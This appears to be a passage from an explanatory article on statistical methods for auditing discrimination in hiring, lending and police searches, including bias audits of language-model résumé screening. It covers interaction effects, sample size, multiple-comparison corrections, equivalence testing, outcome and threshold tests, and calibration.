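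Gaps in opposite directions also seem to play only a small part. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger of pooling with a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, so that the overall selection rates match. If the pymetrics data followed that pattern, adverse impact on White applicants would be about as common as adverse impact on Black applicants. Before correction, it appeared in 17 of 877 positions for White applicants and 136 of 772 for Black applicants. The pooled rates therefore mostly hide differences in the size of a gap that tends to run against Black applicants.

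As in the Berkeley admissions data, the pooled rates also depend on where people apply. Comparing groups within positions avoids this problem.

In most cases, even a breakdown by occupation was too coarse to reveal adverse impact in individual positions. For computer and mathematical jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, but 31.2% of the individual positions showed adverse impact, or 16.7% after correction. Architecture and engineering was the only category with a combined ratio below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and it contained only a few positions. An auditor who followed the advice to test language models by occupation could also miss adverse impact if employers within an occupation use different prompts or models.

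Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate the ratio for each position, which is also how US guidelines define the comparison. New York City's guidance for Local Law 144 instead describes audits that use a vendor's data from multiple employers.

About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers excluded positions with fewer than 30 applicants who did. They expect that this understates the total number of people affected. The percentages could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who do not.

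Applicants also benefit less from variation between employers when many employers use the same vendor. If companies decide independently, an applicant whom one company rejects has a fresh chance at the next. Rejections in the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters were consistent with independent decisions. At pymetrics, the number of applicants who received no recommendation for any position they applied to was higher than would be expected if decisions were independent. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received none. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days, so different models evaluate the same performance.

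### Combinations of race and gender

An average can also combine people whom a system treats differently within the same job. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An, Huang and colleagues, tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, on about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned race and gender. The models scored women higher and Black men lower than comparable candidates. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) concludes that audits should examine combinations of race and gender.

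The following scores are invented, but they have the same pattern:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Black applicants | 69 | 72 | 70.5 |

The effect of race is −1 point for men and zero for women, so the average effect of −0.5 shows only half the penalty for Black men. For the average to be zero, Black women would have to score 73, one point more than White women. An advantage over White men would not be enough, because a test of race compares Black women with White women.

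An auditor who used White men as the only comparison group could wrongly conclude that the system slightly favors Black applicants. In this example, Black applicants average 70.5, half a point more than White men, even though Black men score a point less than White men. The average for Black applicants is higher because it includes women, who score higher than men. Reporting all four averages avoids this error. Subtracting the race gap among men from the race gap among women gives the interaction term, which here is 0 − (−1) = +1.

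An and colleagues tested models that are now old, and the penalty for Black men may not have persisted in newer ones. The later models in the audit by Gao and colleagues favored Black names on average, but that average combines men and women, so it doesn't show whether the models favored Black men.

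## How much data it takes to find a difference in criteria

Splitting an audit by job, employer, race and gender leaves fewer applications for each comparison, so the estimates become less certain. A difference in criteria is also harder to measure than an average group effect, because the auditor must subtract one estimated group effect from another, and both contain errors.

Suppose an auditor submits n applications, half under each group signal, and half of the applications in each group list a degree. The residual standard deviation, s, is the typical distance between a score and the regression's prediction. The average group effect is the difference between two averages of n/2 scores each, while the interaction term combines four averages of n/4 scores each. This makes its standard error, the typical error of an estimate, twice as large:

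standard error of the average group effect = √(2 × s² ÷ (n/2)) = 2s/√n

standard error of the interaction term = √(4 × s² ÷ (n/4)) = 4s/√n

The statistician Andrew Gelman derives these formulas in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An audit has 80% power if a true effect of a given size has an 80% chance of being statistically significant. At the usual 5% level, the effect must be 2.8 times its standard error, which gives

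n for the average group effect = (5.6 × s ÷ effect)²

n for the interaction term = (11.2 × s ÷ interaction)²

In the Malt audit, s was about 0.41 points and the largest difference for Arabic names was about 0.07. An auditor who drew applications at random and wanted to detect effects of that size would need these numbers:

| Effect to detect | Applications needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Average group effect of 0.07 | 1,080 |
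| Interaction of 0.07 | 4,300 |
| Interaction of 0.035 | 17,200 |
| Interaction of 0.14 (+0.07 with a degree, −0.07 without) | 1,080 |

Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes 4 times as much data as detecting the average effect, and detecting an interaction half that size takes 16 times as much. Gelman considers half a reasonable default, since effects usually differ between subgroups without changing direction. Effects that cancel out are easier to detect because the interaction is larger than either effect. If the group signal raises scores by 0.07 among applicants with a degree and lowers them by 0.07 among the rest, the interaction is 0.14. An audit large enough to detect a uniform penalty of 0.07 can therefore also detect this reversal, if the auditor tests the right attribute.

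Rare attributes require more data. If only 10% of applicants have a break in employment, the auditor needs 2.8 times as many applications as for an attribute that half of them have.

In a paired audit, precision depends on how much the score differences within pairs vary, but the standard error of the interaction is still twice that of the average effect. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the standard error of the average racial gap for GPT-5.4-mini was about 0.18 percentage points. If the job postings divided evenly into two types, the standard error of the difference between their racial gaps would be about 0.35 points. Even with 24,024 pairs, the audit would have 80% power only for a difference of about 1 point, such as +0.5 for one type of job and −0.5 for the other.

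An audit designed only to measure an average effect can give misleading results about differences in criteria. In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Gelman calculates that a study with 80% power for an average effect has only 10% power for an interaction half as large. Estimates of that interaction that reach significance would be, on average, more than three times its true size.

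Records of real people often contain too few members of each subgroup to detect a difference. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, had 73% power to detect an error-rate difference of 0.05 with 8,000 patients per group. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was that large, and the median subgroup had 308 patients.

### Testing many criteria at once

Auditors rarely know in advance which attribute a system weighs differently across groups. They can test many attributes or subgroups together, but the available methods don't all test the same thing.

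| Method | What the auditor supplies | Null hypothesis | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint test of interactions | The estimated group effect in each subgroup, with its standard error | The group effect is the same in every subgroup | At least one subgroup differs, perhaps only in the size of the effect |
| Gail–Simon test | The same estimates | No two subgroups have effects in opposite directions | The group signal helps in some subgroups and hurts in others |
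| Permutation test for effect variation | Scores and randomly assigned group signals | The group effect is the same for every applicant | The effect varies, for reasons the test does not identify |
| Causal forest | Scores, group signals and many attributes | None | The auditor has to test the forest's predictions separately |

*Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) describes the joint test and the Gail–Simon test, which Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published in 1985 for medical trials. The joint test divides each subgroup's distance from the average effect by that subgroup's standard error, then adds up the squares of the results. The average gives more weight to precise estimates. In a regression, the equivalent test checks whether adding all the interaction terms improves the fit by more than chance would.

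The Gail–Simon test instead measures each effect's distance from zero in standard errors. It squares these distances, adds them up separately for positive and negative effects, and rejects its null hypothesis only if both sums are large. With two subgroups, this requires one effect to be at least 1.64 standard errors above zero and the other at least 1.64 below.

The following effects are invented. Each has a standard error of 0.03, and the average is zero in both rows.

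| Nurses | Teachers | Drivers | Roofers | Joint statistic (significant above 7.8) | Smaller Gail–Simon sum (significant above 5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.06 | −0.07 | 19.3 | 9.4 |
| +0.12 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 21.3 | 5.3 |

Both tests detect the pattern in the upper row. In the lower row, three small losses offset one large gain. The Gail–Simon test narrowly fails to detect the reversal there because none of the losses is clear on its own.

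Boos and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations. Across six patterns with effects in both directions, the joint test detected variation in 77% to 100% of the simulated trials, but the Gail–Simon test detected the reversal in only 4% to 76%. They also calculated the Gail–Simon test's power in a trial with ten subgroups, two with a reversed effect. If the trial is just large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the reversal.

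The two tests disagreed in a medical trial analyzed by Bayman, Chaloner and Cowles (2014) in *Detecting Qualitative Interaction*. Surgeons operated on patients with bleeding around the brain and cooled half of them during the operation. Among men, 69% of cooled patients recovered well, compared with 57% of the others. Among women, the rates were 64% and 66%. The interaction was significant (p = 0.03), but the Gail–Simon result was not (p > 0.2), because the apparent harm to women was less than half a standard error.

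The joint test is often enough to detect cancellation. If the average effect is exactly zero and the effects vary, some must be positive and others negative. In practice, the auditor knows the average only within a confidence interval, so this argument works best when the variation is large compared with the width of that interval.

### Searching without chosen subgroups

Peng Ding, Avi Feller and Luke Miratrix developed a test that does not require the auditor to choose subgroups. Ding, Feller and Miratrix (2014), in *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation*, start from the hypothesis that the group signal changes every applicant's score by the same amount. The test then works as follows:

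1. Assume a value for this constant effect and subtract it from the scores of all applications with group B's signal.
2. Measure the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions, which should now be similar.
3. Find the p-value of this gap with Fisher's randomization test.
4. Repeat the procedure for every value in a confidence interval for the average effect, keep the largest p-value, and add a small allowance for the chance that the interval misses the true value.

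The test is most useful when the auditor can submit each application only once, as with human employers. Like a comparison of spreads, it can miss a reversal that leaves the overall distributions unchanged. However, Ding and colleagues find it hard to imagine a practical case in which the effects are large but the distributions stay parallel.

An extension tests for variation beyond what known interactions explain. Ding and colleagues applied it to an experiment on Head Start, a US preschool program, and found that the program's effects varied even after accounting for differences by age, dual-language status and initial academic skill. An auditor could similarly check whether interactions with experience and education explain all the variation in a group effect.

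Whether an effect is constant also depends on the scale. If a name adds 0.1 to the log odds of a callback for everyone, it raises a 50% chance by 2.5 percentage points but a 5% chance by only 0.5. An auditor would therefore find an interaction when working in percentage points but not in log odds. A reversal remains a reversal on any scale that preserves the order of the scores, because each effect keeps its direction.

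A causal forest can search many attributes and their combinations for differences in the group effect. It builds many decision trees. Each tree repeatedly splits a random sample of applications by an attribute, choosing splits where the estimated group effects differ most. Averaging the trees gives a predicted group effect for every applicant. The search would find some differences even in pure noise, so the auditor needs to check the predictions on new applications, for example by testing whether the applicants with the highest predicted effects have larger effects than those with the lowest.

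Averaging these predictions within a subgroup can give the wrong answer. In *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026) simulated a randomized experiment with subgroups of 150 and 100 people. The averaged predictions from causal forests and several other methods were biased within the subgroups, even though subgroup membership was one of their inputs. These methods minimize error across the whole sample and smooth out differences, so errors that cancel overall may not cancel within a subgroup.

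Persson and colleagues recommend comparing the average prediction with a direct estimate, the difference in mean outcomes within the subgroup. In a paired audit, the direct estimate is the average score difference between the two versions of each application in the subgroup.

Averaging ratios can also mislead, even when the predictions are perfect. Suppose changing the name on an application raises the callback rate from 10% to 20% for one kind of applicant and lowers it from 50% to 40% for another, equally common kind. The ratios are 2.0 and 0.8. Their average of 1.4 suggests a 40% advantage for the new name, but the overall callback rate is 30% under both names.

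### False positives from many comparisons

With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. Auditors usually correct for this in one of two ways, both of which start by ordering the p-values from smallest to largest.

The Holm method limits the chance of any false positive. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the largest p-value that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/m, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

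Suppose an auditor tests ten interactions and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.019, with the rest above 0.1. Only the smallest is significant under Holm's method, because 0.008 is above 0.05/9. All four are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg. Holm's method is stricter, so it suits an accusation against a particular system, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for criteria to test again.

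Neither method can correct for tests the auditor ran but did not report. The research-methods bloggers at Data Colada suspect that many published interactions arose this way, for example when researchers split their sample at the median of some variable after the planned test failed. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends choosing a few comparisons in advance, applying the Holm correction to them, and disclosing every prompt and model tried.

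Reporting the largest gap among several groups is another source of false positives. Even if the system ignores group, the highest and lowest of six group scores will differ more, on average, than two random scores do. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AgentFairBench* that the expected gap is 2.25 times as large when the noise is normally distributed.

They discovered the problem in an earlier draft of their own work, which compared the spread of scores across six combinations of race and gender with the difference between the scores for two identical requests. They had interpreted the ratio of about 2.4 as substantial bias, but nearly all of it came from this artifact. When they compared the spread with that of six random scores, the median ratio was 0.88 among the results with a stable estimate of noise.

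Morla and colleagues also tested whether the same groups consistently scored higher. They shuffled the group labels within each profile and recalculated the spread of the group averages. They could not use the average spread within profiles, because shuffling a profile's six scores never changes the highest or the lowest. After correction, the differences between groups were significant in 4 of 34 combinations of model, field and prompt. All four were in hiring, and White men's names scored lowest in each, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

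Other measures of variation have the same upward bias, because noise makes groups look more different than they are. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed this for many common measures of how much a model's performance varies across groups. In one real dataset, the differences were no longer significant after the correction.

Separate penalties can look like an interaction when they add up, as with White men without degrees. Many audits report a special bias against a combination of identities when its disadvantage exceeds that of each identity alone. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and Shukla (2026) instead predict each subgroup's score by adding up the separate effects, then test whether the actual score differs. Much of the reported bias can come from separate effects, but they found a few interactions that remained. They also added artificial interactions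 and found that the older criterion, with a corrected significance test, detected only 32% of them.

### Repeated answers from the same model

Asking a model the same question thousands of times gives an auditor a more precise estimate of its average answer to that question, but does not show how it would respond to other names, résumés or instructions. The repeated answers are not independent pieces of evidence. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that analyzing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people makes confidence intervals too narrow.

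*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (answers per cluster − 1)

A cluster is a set of related answers, such as all those for one name, and ρ is the correlation between answers in the same cluster. Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent answers. With 10 names, 100 answers per name and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 92 independent answers.

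Estimates of an interaction avoid part of this problem if every name appears both with and without the qualification. A name that lowers every score by half a point then does not affect the estimated interaction. But if the model weighs a degree differently for two names that signal the same group, comparing only a few names could still produce a false difference between groups.

Clustered standard errors do not fully correct this when there are few clusters, such as the 16 briefs in the Malt audit. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 models as clusters, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%.

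In the study by Morla and colleagues, the p-value depends heavily on which results are counted as independent. They divided their hiring profiles into two halves and tested four models on each, which gave eight rankings of the six groups. White men's names came last in seven. Treating the eight rankings as independent gives p = 0.00002, but all the models saw the same profiles and names. Counting only the two halves as independent gives 1/6 × 1/6, or p = 0.028. That figure assumes the researchers had predicted in advance that White men would come last. Without that prediction, the relevant figure is the chance that two random rankings would put the same group last, which is 1 in 6. The benchmark also used only five names per group, too few to separate the effect of a group from the effects of its particular names.

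Near-identical answers can also inflate standardized effect sizes. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores, so it can be very large when a model gives nearly the same score every time. This makes it harder to interpret than a difference in points. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of résumé screening, reports a penalty of d = 6.9 for White men on one human-resources résumé and attributes its highest values partly to this repetition.

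The usual standard errors of a regression can be wrong for a similar reason. They assume that scores contain random noise, but many scoring systems always give the same application the same score. The residuals are then only the differences between the scores and a weighted sum of the attributes. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, recommend robust standard errors, which don't assume that these differences are equally large for all applications. On quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois, the correction raised some standard errors and lowered others, by a factor of up to 2.6.

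### Showing that a difference is small

A small audit will miss most differences in criteria, so a nonsignificant result does not show that a system applies the same criteria across groups. In a very large audit, even trivial differences will be statistically significant. Equivalence testing addresses both problems by comparing the difference with a tolerance, the largest difference the auditor considers acceptable.

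The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least as large as the tolerance. If the auditor rejects this in both directions, the data support the conclusion that any difference is smaller than the tolerance. At the 5% level, this happens when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.07 points, an interval from −0.01 to +0.05 passes. An interval from −0.04 to +0.10 is inconclusive, even though it includes zero.

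Huang and Hooker recommend this approach for regulators, with three possible verdicts: pass, fail and insufficient information. The company must show that its system complies, so it cannot pass by supplying too little data. Their insurance data also show why significance alone is a poor standard. In a test for rating factors that stand in for race, all 34 insurers had statistically significant results, but only 16 exceeded the tolerance.

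To support a claim of equal criteria, the auditor has to test the interaction terms for equivalence, not just the average group effect. With s = 0.41 and a tolerance of 0.07, the test needs about 4,700 applications to have an 80% chance of passing a system with no difference in an attribute's weight. The same test of the average effect needs about 1,200. The auditor has to test each attribute separately and can call the criteria equivalent only for those that pass.

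The right balance between false accusations and missed violations depends on the audit's purpose. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) proposes separate tests for certifying a violation, where the main concern is a false accusation, and for early screening, where the main concern is missing a violation.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran studied whether the format of a model's answer changes the direction of its bias. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favored minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran's study covered 40,726 requests, and they used equivalence tests to interpret its 36 null comparisons.

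None of the 12 interactions between group and answer format was significant after correction. For Black names in hiring, the estimated interaction was +0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. That interval includes a reversal as large as the one in the aid study, so the interaction test alone could not rule out a reversal of that size.

The equivalence tests were more informative. Vohra and Ravikiran set their tolerances at the size of the effects in the aid study. For Black names in hiring, the data ruled out an advantage in ratings larger than 0.084 points, which is within the tolerance of 0.090. The data also ruled out a ranking penalty larger than 0.052 positions, within the tolerance of 0.067, but only after the researchers had seen the initial result and collected more data. The ranking data for lending and emergency care were too imprecise to rule out a penalty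 of that size.

Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest group effect measured, although the difference between the two was not significant. If an audit always listed one group first, this advantage could look like a preference for that group.

Vohra and Ravikiran did not test whether a qualification counted more for one group than for another, so their equivalence bounds apply only to average group effects.

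## Finding different standards in records of real decisions

Researchers and regulators can't always submit test applications. They may have only an employer's or lender's records of who applied, who was accepted and sometimes how the accepted applicants later performed.

An analyst can regress the recorded decisions on the applicants' attributes and include an interaction between group membership and each attribute, as in a factorial audit. Omitted variables are a greater danger than in an audit because real applicants' attributes are correlated. Suppose a lender applies one rule to everyone, and the rule counts savings, but the records don't include them. If long credit histories go with large savings in group B but not in group A, the estimated weight on credit history will be larger in group B, and the lender will appear to use different standards for the two groups.

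Adding controls can also hide a real difference, a problem that *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) calls included-variable bias. For example, if a rule penalizes applicants from mostly Black neighborhoods, controlling for neighborhood would hide much of the rule's effect.

Records of later outcomes, such as job performance or loan repayment, also show whether people who received the same score or decision did equally well.

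### Differential prediction in employment tests

One such method compares test scores with later performance. *Test Bias* (Cleary, 1966) defines a test as biased for a group if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. Cleary compared Black and White students' scores on the Scholastic Aptitude Test with their grades at three colleges. At two of the colleges, the two groups' regression lines did not differ significantly. At the third, the test overpredicted Black students' grades.

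Employment researchers use the same method with job performance in place of grades:

performance = a + b·score + c·G + d·G·score

This equation has the same form as the loan equation, but c and d now describe how well the score predicts performance in each group, not how the employer treated anyone. If d is zero and c is negative, members of group B perform worse than members of group A with the same score, and a single line fitted to both groups overpredicts performance for everyone in group B. If d is not zero, the two groups' lines cross. When they cross within the range of real scores, the single line overpredicts performance for some members of group B and underpredicts it for others.

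In this invented example, the two groups are the same size and have the same test scores:

| Test score | Performance in group A | Performance in group B | Prediction from a single line | Error for group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38 | 44 | 41 | −3 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 62 | 56 | 59 | +3 |

The errors for group B average zero, so comparing average predicted and actual performance would not reveal a problem. Even Cleary's definition might not cover this case, because the errors are not consistently in one direction.

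Unequal test reliability could produce these lines. Aguinis and Culpepper show in *Improving Our Understanding of Predictive Bias in Testing* that the observed slope equals the slope for true ability times the test's reliability, plus a term for omitted variables. If performance rises by 0.75 points per point of true ability in both groups, and reliability is 0.8 in group A and 0.4 in group B, the observed slopes are 0.6 and 0.3, as in the table.

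Software for this kind of analysis reports several averages of the gap between the lines. RDocumentation's *compute_dmod_par* describes a signed index, which averages the gaps across group B's scores, and an unsigned index, which averages the sizes of the gaps regardless of direction. Both are divided by the standard deviation of group A's performance. In the example, group A's line minus group B's line is −6, 0 and +6 points, so before that division the signed average is 0 and the unsigned average is 4. The software also reports overprediction and underprediction separately, which shows who gains and who loses.

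### Slopes and intercepts in real employment data

A committee of the US National Research Council applied the method to the General Aptitude Test Battery, a government test for job seekers. *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*, a chapter of its report, covers 72 studies of different jobs, with 6,290 Black employees and 11,923 nonminority employees. The slopes differed significantly in 2 studies, fewer than the 3 or 4 expected by chance at the 5% level. The intercepts differed significantly in 26 of the other 70, and in 25 of those the nonminority line was higher.

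Most of the studies were too small to detect a difference in slopes, but together they give some evidence of one. The slope was steeper for nonminority employees in 47 of the 72, and the average difference was significantly above zero. The two groups' lines usually did not cross among the employees studied. A single equation overpredicted Black employees' performance by a median of 0.05 standard deviations at low scores, 0.13 at average scores and 0.18 at high scores.

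These results depend on whether the performance measure is fair, and most of the studies used supervisors' ratings. The committee cites a review in which White supervisors rated the average White employee above 64% of Black employees, while Black supervisors rated the average Black employee above 67% of White employees. If supervisors underrate everyone in a group by the same amount, the test will appear to overpredict that group's performance. If they underrate only its best performers, the slope will also be too low. But a second review found racial differences of about the same size in ratings and in objective measures such as units produced, so biased ratings are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

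College data provide stronger evidence that slopes differ. Aguinis and Culpepper compared 29,734 Black and 304,372 White students in 247 entering college classes. In every class, a model with different slopes and intercepts fit better than one with different intercepts alone. But a better fit does not show that the lines cross within the range of real scores.

Employers also have performance records only for the people they hired. In the invented example, an employer that hires only applicants with scores above 60 would see overprediction for group B and have no data on the underprediction below 50. This selection also narrows the range of scores, which can distort the estimated relationship between scores and performance. Researchers disagree about how to correct for the narrower range. According to Aguinis and Culpepper, one research team concluded in 2020 that ability tests often underpredict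 Hispanic workers' performance. A 2023 reanalysis that made no such correction to the gap in test scores concluded that the tests overpredict it.

### Test questions with crossing curves

Test designers also look for bias in individual questions. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability have different chances of answering it correctly depending on their group. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the idea to a 1968 study by Cleary and Thomas Hilton, which tested for interactions between race and test question. Designers cannot observe ability directly, so they usually compare people with the same total score.

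The difference is uniform if the question is harder for one group at every level of ability. It is nonuniform if its size varies with ability, and in the crossing form it also changes direction:

| Ability | Group A answers correctly | Group B answers correctly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 30% | 45% | +15 |
| Medium | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| High | 90% | 75% | −15 |

A signed index averages the differences across levels of ability, so it is zero here if the levels are equally common. An unsigned index, which ignores the direction of the differences, is 10 points. The curves cross because the question distinguishes strong from weak test takers better in group A than in group B.

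Hutchinson and Mitchell propose a similar check for machine learning. An analyst could compare the incomes of loan applicants from different groups who have the same predicted chance of repayment. If group B's incomes are higher than the other group's at a low predicted chance and lower at a high one, the model may weigh income differently by group. But the difference could also come from debts or other inputs, so it is a reason to examine the model further. The check also uses the score to decide which applicants are comparable, and the score may itself be biased.

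### The outcome test and its misleading averages

The economist Gary Becker proposed the outcome test, which requires no information about applicants' qualifications. It compares success rates among the people accepted, and treats a group's higher rate as a sign that the group was held to a higher standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that if borrowers from a minority group repay more often than White borrowers, the lender may have accepted only exceptionally qualified minority applicants.

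The bar determines the chance of repayment for the last applicant accepted, but the outcome test uses the average for everyone accepted. That average also depends on how many applicants are far above the bar, a problem known as inframarginality. Consider a lender with these applicants:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 100 |
| 75% | 100 | 100 |
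| 90% | 100 | 0 |

Two possible lending rules give these results:

| Minimum chance of repaying | Repayment in group A | Repayment in group B | What the outcome test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for both groups | 82.5% | 75% | A higher bar for group A |
| 50% for group A, 70% for group B | 75% | 75% | The same bar |

Both conclusions are wrong. The first rule sets the same bar for both groups, but group A has more applicants far above it. Under the second rule, the lender accepts members of group A with a 60% chance of repaying and rejects members of group B with the same chance. Equal repayment rates hide this double standard, much as a zero average effect can hide different criteria.

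Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, reduce the risk of a false finding by also comparing acceptance rates. Their test indicates a higher standard for a group only if its members are accepted less often and those accepted succeed more often. Under the first rule above, the lender accepts 67% of group A and 50% of group B, so the two comparisons conflict and the test is inconclusive. The test is also inconclusive under the second rule, so it misses a real difference there.

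Gaebler and Goel prove that a positive finding is correct if one group's share of applicants steadily rises or steadily falls as the chance of success increases. This condition can fail when success is easier to predict in one group. In one of their examples, a lender requires a 50% chance of repayment from everyone. It accepts 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and the repayment rates among those accepted are 62% and 67%. The test would wrongly indicate a higher bar for the second group.

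The condition held approximately in data on online lending, law school, bail and police searches, although the researchers had to estimate each person's chance of success. In simulations based on these data, the test's positive findings were nearly always correct.

### Estimating the bar itself

The threshold test by Simoiu and colleagues estimates each group's bar directly. They developed it for police searches of stopped drivers, where a lower bar is the unfavorable one because officers need less suspicion to search. The test uses only the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find contraband, and it assumes that decisions work as follows:

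1. Each driver has some probability of carrying contraband, drawn from a distribution that depends on the driver's race and the police department.
2. An officer searches the driver if this probability exceeds the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with that same probability.

For any distribution and threshold, the model predicts a search rate and a success rate. The researchers look for the distribution and threshold that best reproduce the real rates.

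A search rate and a success rate are not enough to determine the threshold for one group in one department, because the average and spread of the distribution are both unknown. Simoiu and colleagues give an example with search rates of 71% and 64% and success rates of 39% and 44%. Thresholds of 30% for the first group and 35% for the second fit these numbers, but so do thresholds of 30% and 25%, which reverse the direction of discrimination.

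To choose between such possibilities, the test combines data from many departments. It assumes that the average and spread in each department each have one component for race and another for the department. With four racial groups and 100 departments, this assumption reduces the unknowns from 1,200 to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. Gaebler and Goel object that the results are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them.

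Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina. They estimated thresholds of 15% for White drivers, 13% for Asian drivers, 7% for Black drivers and 6% for Hispanic drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, where they expected no discrimination, the thresholds were nearly equal.

In Raleigh, the outcome test and the threshold test gave opposite results. Police searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of White drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches. The outcome test suggests discrimination against White drivers, but the estimated threshold was 6% for Black drivers and 9% for White drivers. In the model, searches of Black drivers succeeded more often because officers could easily identify a larger share of Black drivers as likely to have contraband.

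The model treats unrecorded evidence about a driver as part of the variation in probabilities, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor changes the threshold. For example, if officers need less suspicion at night and stop more Black drivers at night, the test could indicate discrimination where there is none.

A single threshold per group can also hide differences that run in opposite directions. A lender might set a higher bar for group B among applicants with short credit histories and a lower one among those with long histories. An analyst would have to test each kind of applicant separately to find this. Simoiu and colleagues ran their test separately by year, time of day, age and gender, and the thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers were lower every time.

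The bar in these tests is a minimum chance of success, so groups held to the same bar may still face different criteria. In the reliability example, an estimated quality of 60 required a signal of 62.5 in group A but 75 in group B. The threshold test is designed to find the same bar for both groups in such a case. Simoiu and colleagues state that they do not test for this kind of statistical discrimination.

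### Calibration across many subgroups

When a scoring system predicts probabilities, an analyst can check whether they are accurate for each group. In a system that is calibrated within groups, for example, 80% of applicants given an 80% chance of repaying do repay, whichever group they belong to.

Predictions can be calibrated for a broad group even when errors within it cancel out. Suppose the system gives each of 200 members of group B an 80% chance of repaying. Half have short credit histories, and 90% of them repay. The other half have long histories, and 70% of them repay. The overall repayment rate is 80%, as predicted, but the system underrates people with short histories and overrates people with long ones. This would happen if the system gave the length of credit history too much weight in group B.

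In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard called multicalibration, which requires predictions to be approximately calibrated in every subgroup of a large collection. To achieve it, an algorithm searches for a subgroup and a prediction level where the average error exceeds a tolerance, corrects those predictions, and repeats the search until no such errors remain. If the collection includes the subgroup of group B members with short credit histories, the algorithm would correct the error in the example.

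One measure of multicalibration weights errors by subgroup size, so it can hide large errors in small subgroups, as can the unfairness measure from Kearns and colleagues. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore also reports the largest unweighted subgroup error, although noise tends to inflate the largest of many estimates.

Multicalibration can require different criteria for different groups. If a credit record predicts repayment less reliably in group B, for example, an accurate system must give it less weight there. Calibration tests can detect differences in weight that the outcomes do not justify, but they do not show whether the weights are equal.

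Lenders observe repayment only for applicants they accept, just as employers observe job performance only for people they hire. If a lender underrates members of group B with short credit histories so badly that it rejects them all, it will have no repayment records from which to detect the mistake.

### Missing and inferred group labels

All these methods require data on each person's group, which many records omit. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Cleary obtained students' race from an admissions office, a list of Black students kept by the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, and class photographs. Analysts today may infer race from surnames and addresses.

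Random errors in these labels make differences between groups look smaller. Suppose 80% of the people labeled as group A belong to A and 20% belong to B, and the reverse is true for those labeled as group B. The measured difference between the labeled groups is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one. In the loan example, the conditional group effects of −10 and +10 would appear as −6 and +6.

Group labels that are more accurate for some applicants than for others can create a false interaction. Suppose a lender takes 10 points off every score in group B, and the labels are 80% accurate among applicants with short credit histories but 60% accurate among those with long ones. The measured penalties would be 6 points and 2 points. The lender would appear to penalize group B applicants with short histories more harshly, although the penalty is the same for everyone in the group.

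### Balanced training data and biased outcomes

Biased outcomes are a problem for developers as well as auditors. If a system learns discrimination from employers' past decisions, a test that treats those decisions as correct may not detect it. Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *The Illusion of Fairness*, using data from an earlier field experiment on age discrimination.

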